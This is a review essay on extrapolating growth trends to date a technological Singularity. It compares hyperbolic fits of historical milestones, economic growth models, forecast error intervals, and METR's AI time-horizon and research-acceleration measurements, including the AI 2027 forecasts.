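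Korotayev gives a serious reply in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* He considers whether the acceleration could be a product of the Weber–Fechner law, the psychological rule that people perceive differences in proportion rather than in absolute amounts. Ten recent years, for example, seem longer than ten years in the Stone Age. He accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbola, but concludes that real acceleration explains most of the pattern in Panov's and Modis's lists.

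He is probably right about human history, because estimates of world population also show acceleration, and they aren't based on memories of great events. But the calculated date depends on the last few milestones, so overrating one or two recent events would be enough to make it wrong, even if bias doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Do independent lists agree?

Korotayev's strongest argument was that two people who did not know of each other's work produced lists with almost the same blow-up date. Nazaretyan (2017) went further in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writing that Australian, Russian and American researchers had independently calculated a crucial turning point near the middle of this century.

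Korotayev himself checked the claim that three calculations agreed and found it was wrong. The Australian, Graeme Snooks, had not calculated a date. The American, Kurzweil, had not extended a hyperbola, because he thought the curve was exponential. Only Panov had made the calculation, and his result was 2004, not the date in the claim.

Korotayev's two dates, 2027 and 2029, are close, but he used the same method for both lists. The method of Bellina and colleagues gives dates 42 years apart for the same lists, or 22 years apart after the correction to Modis's calendar. Their fits, which they forced through the latest figures, gave 2084 for population and 2048 for world economic output. They concluded that a reliable date is almost impossible to obtain and that any estimate depends strongly on where the data end.

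They also object to combining the population curve with the milestone lists, because population itself followed a hyperbola, whereas in the lists only the rate at which milestones occur does. In their model, population grows through encounters between pairs of people, while milestones come from combining any number of earlier innovations. Korotayev acknowledges the mathematical difference but argues that population and milestones are connected, because a larger population produces milestones faster.

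The agreement between the lists is still evidence of a regular acceleration, but the two authors' viewpoints were less independent than their sources. Dobrolyubov points out that the last four historical phases in the scheme Panov used, from the medieval to the post-industrial, come from European history. A historian of China might have divided the past thousand years differently, and the calculated date depends mostly on those years.

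### Smooth curve, steps or separate eras

Bellina and colleagues think the blow-up date is a product of using smooth curves. Milestones come one at a time, and a formula that moves forward in fixed steps never reaches infinity on a particular date. They used such a formula to forecast milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which comes after their blow-up date of 2058.

However, the way they applied it still gives a date. They moved forward one milestone at a time, and their formula makes each interval about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones would still occur by about 2103 in their calendar. Replacing the smooth curve with steps of this kind only delays the Singularity by 45 years.

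Analysts can make a bigger change by not assuming that growth follows a single law. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, collected 54 estimates of world economic output over two million years. The best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004, was wrong by 10 percent on average, compared with only 1.8 percent for a sum of four exponentials.

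| Era | Output doubles every | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

On this view, a faster-growing kind of economy begins as a tiny part of the old one and eventually outgrows it. Each part grows at a steady rate, so output is finite on every date, even though growth seems to accelerate continuously when viewed over a long period.

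The comparison somewhat unfairly favours the exponentials. Four exponentials have eight adjustable constants, compared with two or three for a hyperbola, and a formula with more constants can follow the data more closely. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the unnamed era and thought it might only be smoothing the change from farming to industry.

Hanson did test the formula well, though. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. A second formula, in which three eras affect one another, predicted 22-fold growth. Hanson still preferred the second formula, which implied that the industrial economy was speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. That has not happened so far. Bellina and colleagues put growth in 2019 to 2022 at about 3 percent a year, which doubles output in about 23 years.

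Hanson also asked when the next era might begin. If the economy grew by as much in the industrial era as in an earlier one, his first formula gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier era he used for comparison. The second gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, and a different way of measuring growth within an era changed these to 2067, 2075 or 2120. Even without a blow-up date, the dates spanned about two centuries, and three had already passed.

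Hanson's estimate of how fast the new economy would grow also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email from June 1998, Hanson (1998) suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000, his preferred formula gave about two weeks. Growth at either rate would transform the world, so this disagreement matters less than the one about the date.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned the hyperbola itself in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that estimates of population and output before modern times are too unreliable to show a gradual acceleration over thousands of years. The record does clearly show a large jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution. A hyperbola can fit slow growth followed by a jump, but so can other curves, and the jump may have had causes that will not recur.

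Doubt about the early data is reasonable, since few governments counted their people before the eighteenth century and nobody measured world output. This doubt weakens the case for a blow-up date but doesn't make rapid growth unlikely. If AI began a new era of the kind Hanson describes, nobody could calculate its timing from ancient harvest and population figures.

### Two fits to the growth of AI

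Analysts who use data about AI itself do not have to guess at ancient history, but they still have to choose what to count. In February 2026, the programmer Cam Pedersen collected five measures for *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* and half-jokingly announced a Singularity on 18 July 2034. The measures were scores on an exam for language models, the amount of text processing that a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written with an AI assistant, and the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly as AI models grow.

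He first tried to fit all five measures with hyperbolas that shared one blow-up date. The calculation kept returning the latest date he allowed, because most of the measures rose in roughly straight lines, and a hyperbola fits a straight line best when its blow-up date is infinitely far away. He then fitted each measure separately and accepted a date only if both earlier and later dates fit worse, a test that only the count of papers passed.

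The other four measures did not affect the date. After a reader noticed that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them, and the date did not change by even a millisecond. When he left out the papers, the date returned to the limit of the search.

Some of Pedersen's measures were unlikely to pass. Exam scores and the share of code cannot rise above 100 percent, so neither can go to infinity, and the series on code had only two data points. He also used the logarithm of the amount of processing per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerated. The finding about machines depends heavily on how he chose and scaled his measures, and the finding about excitement depends on the use of a fashionable word, which researchers might stop using.

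Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, also counted papers but reached the opposite conclusion. They counted all AI papers in a large online archive from 2008 to 2023, and well-known AI systems since 1950. They assumed that AI develops in waves, each of which follows a logistic curve. They calculate that the present wave grew fastest in mid-2024 based on systems, and in late 2024 based on papers. They expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and conclude that a Singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

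Their data end in 2023, before the supposed peak, so they observed growth but no slowdown. As with Modis's milestones, the second half of the curve comes from the assumption that it mirrors the first. Jin and colleagues also tried a formula of the kind that Johansen and Sornette had used, with a critical date and ripples that become shorter as that date approaches. For the total number of systems, it had an R-squared of 0.9995, against 0.9996 for the three logistic waves, and the two were practically tied on a measure that also penalises extra constants. Their choice between a gentle slowdown and a critical date was therefore based mainly on their view of how AI develops.

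The date of the peak also changes when they divide the data differently.

| What they counted | Year of fastest growth |
|---|---|
| All systems | 2024 |
| Systems from universities | 2017 |
| Systems from industry | 2022 |
| Joint systems | 2021 |
| All AI papers | 2024 |
| Papers on language | 2022 |
| Papers on machine learning | 2025 |
| Papers on how people use computers | 2026 |

A total cannot reach its fastest growth after all of its parts have reached theirs. At least one of the four dates for systems must therefore be wrong, unless systems outside these three groups account for the total's later date.

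New counts could not yet show whether Jin and colleagues are right about the number of systems. If they are, the number should still be growing at about 92 percent of its fastest rate at the end of 2026, and at about 64 percent in mid-2030. The 8 percent slowdown by the end of 2026 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years.

The abilities of AI systems are a better test of the conclusion about a Singularity than the number of systems, because counting gives a minor model the same weight as one that can do a researcher's work. Growth in the number of systems and papers may well have peaked in 2024, but progress in what AI can do did not peak then. METR estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast in late 2026 as before, despite the predicted slowdown in the growth of new systems by that time.

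Jin and colleagues could reply that a new wave has begun, since they allowed for a breakthrough. But they give no rule for recognising one before it shows up in the counts. If a new wave has begun, the fading of the old one by 2040 is no reason to think a Singularity is far off.

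## How wide the error is when a trend is extended

Von Foerster and colleagues gave a date of 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years, and Johansen and Sornette gave 2052, plus or minus ten. Both errors measure how closely the data fix one constant in a formula, assuming the formula is right. A formula that fits past data well therefore has a small error even if people are about to stop behaving as it describes.

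An analyst needs a prediction interval to tell how precisely a trend can predict a date. This interval is the range in which a future quantity should fall with a stated probability, such as 95 percent.

### Fitted constants and future surprises

Suppose the price of a product has fallen by an average of 10 percent a year for 50 years. An analyst can estimate the average closely from such a long record, and the error in that estimate would shrink almost to nothing if the record were long enough. But next year's price may also depend on a strike or a new factory that nobody knows about yet. A prediction interval has to allow for such surprises, so it is wider than an interval that covers only the error in the average.

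How much the error grows as a forecast reaches further ahead depends on whether surprises last. Suppose a strike raises a falling price for a year. If the price then returns to its old path, such surprises do not add up, and a forecast for 20 years ahead can be nearly as good as one for next year. If the price instead resumes its fall from the level it reached during the strike, each surprise shifts the whole future path and the errors accumulate.

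Even a prediction interval is too narrow if the analyst calculates it from the wrong curve. The analyst can check for this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. The errors measured this way include those caused by choosing the wrong curve. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) mentions several studies that found intervals to be too narrow when forecasters based them on how well a curve fitted its own data.

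### Forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and milk. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. Many of the remaining 53 records covered only 15 or 20 years.

They assumed that surprises last. In their model, the logarithm of this year's cost equals last year's, plus an average yearly change, plus a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If an analyst estimates the average from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of the shocks, is

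(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which would be there even if the analyst knew the average change perfectly. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated average, and it grows with the square of τ. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the error in the estimated average matters more than future shocks. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the size of the shocks, and matters only when the record is short.

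Transistor prices illustrate how this affects a threshold date. In the data, they fell by about 40 percent a year over 38 years, and the yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly a quarter of the price. The table shows the formula's results for these figures.

| Years ahead | Typical error in the price | Typical error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8-fold | 1.2 years |
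| 10 | 2.4-fold | 1.8 years |
| 20 | 3.9-fold | 2.7 years |
| 40 | 9.5-fold | 4.5 years |

The typical error at 20 years would be 2.7 years, and a 95 percent interval would extend about twice that far in each direction. A forecaster could still date a price 20 years ahead to within about five and a half years, which is useful for many purposes. With only five yearly changes to work from, the typical error would rise to 6.8 years.

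Transistors were also steadier than most technologies that improved as fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress usually came with larger shocks. A typical technology with the same rate of improvement would have a standard deviation of about 0.40, which raises the typical error at 20 years to 4.6 years. They also found that good years tend to follow good years, which can make these errors up to about 40 percent larger.

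To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made every forecast of up to 20 years that the data allowed, 6,391 in all, basing each on only the previous five yearly changes. Once they accounted for runs of good and bad years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted. After rescaling, errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. The records contained several structural breaks, but these were too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond could therefore estimate, for example, that solar panels had only about a 5 percent chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

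This is some of the best evidence that extrapolation works. It makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is, because the researchers used the complete records to decide which technologies had improved, and a forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to leave out. It also covers only costs, and predicting when AI will arrive depends on other things too. Kurzweil's forecast of what $1,000 would buy in 2023 was wrong by a factor of 100, far more than the typical fourfold error for transistors over 20 years. Bad luck alone probably does not explain that. He assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, and a prediction interval calculated from his curve would have included the same assumption.

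Using a second method may not reveal such an error, because two methods that use the same history can give nearly the same date and both be wrong. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, by which costs fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

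### A spread of blow-up dates

Shocks have a larger effect on hyperbolic growth, because a lucky decade also speeds up the growth that follows. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) includes this effect in a model of world output, built for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

In the model, the growth rate at each moment depends on the size of the economy and on a random shock. Fitting it to estimates of output since 10,000 BC gives a distribution of possible futures. In almost all of them output eventually goes to infinity, and the median year for this is 2047.

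Roodman (2020) reports that most past observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model were perfectly calibrated, only a fifth would have, which suggests that its shocks are, if anything, too large for most of history. But the model fits two periods badly. It gives only about a one in ten chance to a departure as large as the nineteenth-century surge in growth, and growth in recent decades has been more stable than it predicted.

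The stable growth is the more serious problem for the date. According to the fitted model, an economy as large as today's should normally grow by around 7 percent a year, more than twice the actual rate. In the model, the slowest part of the acceleration is therefore already over. If growth first has to climb from 3 percent to 7, the blow-up date should be much later than 2047.

Roodman himself called the result implausible. He wrote that the failure of the 1960 population formula "should instill humility in anyone trying to predict the human trajectory", and thought that environmental damage or runaway AI might cause an implosion instead. In a new version of the paper, Roodman (2026) still obtains 2047 but concludes more modestly that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

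A distribution of dates is more informative than a single year with a margin of ten years because it shows how much chance could shift the date if the growth law is right. It doesn't show how likely the law is to be right. If growth instead follows Hanson's separate eras of exponential growth, for instance, there is no blow-up date in any possible future.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

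The most widely used trend for AI itself is METR's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve programming, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

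A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. The AI usually finishes them much faster, but it can't do everything that a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers, because they start without knowing the project, and says that most jobs are messier than its tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196.5 days (about six and a half months). An earlier set of tasks gave almost the same figure, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. Recent progress has been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's chart as four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

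Four months is about 122 days, well outside the confidence interval for the whole period. Both figures can be right, because the interval shows how precisely the average pace is known. If the pace has changed, even a very precise average can be a poor guide to next year.

The difference matters a great deal over ten doublings, which make the horizon about a thousand times longer. A horizon of 16-hour tasks would grow to tasks of about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

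| Increase in task length | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand times (10 doublings) | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| A million times (20 doublings) | 6.7 years | 11.7 years |

Counting from December 2026, ten doublings would end in spring 2030 at the faster pace or autumn 2032 at the slower one. Nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough for a Singularity. If it had to be a thousand times longer still, the dates would become summer 2033 and summer 2038. A thousandfold disagreement about the threshold therefore moves the date by 3.3 or 5.8 years. Hardware forecasts were attractive because they tolerated errors in the threshold in the same way.

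Because the horizon doubles every four to seven months, many measurement errors change the projected date fairly little. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon at 80 percent reliability as 25 minutes. Requiring 80 percent reliability would delay reaching a threshold by two and a half doublings, or 10 to 17 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by five to eight months. None of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

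Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly through this range without the model having improved unusually fast. Outside this range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, which supports METR's use of doublings for longer tasks.

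*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If so, neither the slope of a trend nor the distance to a threshold has a definite meaning. The objection seems too strong for task length, since an employer can put a value on eight hours of work. It is fairer for indexes that combine many test scores into one number.

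The measurements have also become less reliable as the models have improved. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, but had affected earlier models less. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

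Such tasks are closer to research than programming with a clear right answer is, so a date based on the original trend could be too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work grew as fast as METR's trend, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 20 months to three years. Naam argues that OpenAI's real horizon is growing more slowly and the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

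### The AI 2027 forecasts

The AI Futures Project has used METR's trend for some of the most closely watched AI forecasts. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. The forecast behind it allowed task length to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

The curve soon looked too steep. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the curve reached an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of that year, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. By the end of 2025, the median forecast for an "automated coder" from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

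Then the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028, more than a year earlier than it had been about three months before, and moved Eli Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. In mid-2026 the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier and said it felt somewhat more confident. In November it expected the full automation of AI research, a harder milestone than the automated coder, in 2027.

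| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | AI takes over programming | 2027 |
| End of 2025, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026, whole group | Full automation of AI research | 2027 |

The group's revisions went in both directions, which is to its credit. If a forecaster's dates always moved later, as the blow-up date for population did for half a century, readers could predict the next revision, and the forecaster should already have made it. But when careful forecasters change their medians by a year or more within months, nobody should treat the latest median as accurate to within a year.

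The main criticism of the group's model is about the shape of its curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the model has 33 adjustable constants. One of them determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder, and changing it could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simple calculation shows why such a constant matters so much. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before it, the same time, or 10 percent more.

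| Each doubling takes | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| The same time | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 percent more time | 5.3 years | 19.1 years |

For the next doubling or two, the three cases differ by less than a month, which is far too small a difference to detect given measurement error. After 20 doublings they differ by 16 years. In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.3 years, so the small change also turns an exponential trend into one with a blow-up date.

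The simpler model in METR's note has eight constants and does not use time horizons. It is easier to understand and criticise, but leaving out a constant does not remove the doubt about its value, because the modeller has then assumed one value and given all others zero probability.

Past data do not show which row is right. The doubling time fell from about seven months to four, which could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a one-time change. *METR Time Horizons* favours a one-time change. The writer attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and expects the pace to slow once companies spend a large share of their computing power on this training. The writer still took the current pace as a sign that human-level AI might be about three years away.

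### When the trend is too slow

Extending a trend can underestimate growth, although critics of extrapolation usually warn that growth will slow down. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with a one in five chance of less than 15 hours and a one in five chance of more than 40.

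By February, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Even if that figure doubled only every seven months, it would reach 32 hours by December, and if it doubled every four months, it would reach 68. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few long tasks and had sometimes guessed how long people would need for them. But the forecast looked too low within weeks, even though Cotra had already adjusted the trend upwards.

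METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed was a bigger surprise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. Results from Anthropic's unreleased models made it much harder to believe that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace, as someone could have argued from public models alone.

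Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

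Here too, the confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, since both 1.1 and 1.4 lie below it. The table shows what each figure would mean for a milestone six years away at the old pace.

| Speed-up | Basis | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 5.5 years |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 4.3 years |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 3.2 years |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 2.1 years |

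These dates assume that the pace changes once and then stays the same. If the pace started at twice the old rate and doubled every year, six years of progress would take two years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how that could happen. AI improves through greater computing power and better methods. If AI assistance speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and only the work gets faster, the work must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra suggests that the speed-up in researchers' work may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally put it at about twelvefold.

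If better AI then speeds up research further, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The calculation depends on a chain of rough assumptions, and Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain. Like Yudkowsky's series of doublings, it also depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Research also needs the judgement that AI models lacked in METR's later tests.

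### Ranges, conditions and early signs

When a price trend has decades of data behind it, an analyst can give a range of dates with a tested probability. METR's AI trend goes back only to 2019, and nobody has tested AI forecasts across dozens of similar cases, as Farmer and Lafond did for costs. A range that covers both a four-month and a seven-month doubling time is a reasonable start, but it should be wider because doublings may become easier or harder and the threshold is unknown.

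A forecaster can also state the conditions a forecast depends on, as in "If task length keeps doubling every four months, AI will handle year-long projects by a certain date." People can check this claim as the data arrive and act on it before the date.

Trends are perhaps most useful as early signs. A person can check whether AI is speeding up AI research by comparing this year's pace with last year's, without choosing a threshold for the Singularity or extending a curve to reach it. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

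Even this comparison is difficult because estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

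Governments and companies already rely on this kind of work. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on what AI can do and the risks it poses. METR has assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the British government's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office.

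However, outsiders cannot fully check the most important recent result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.
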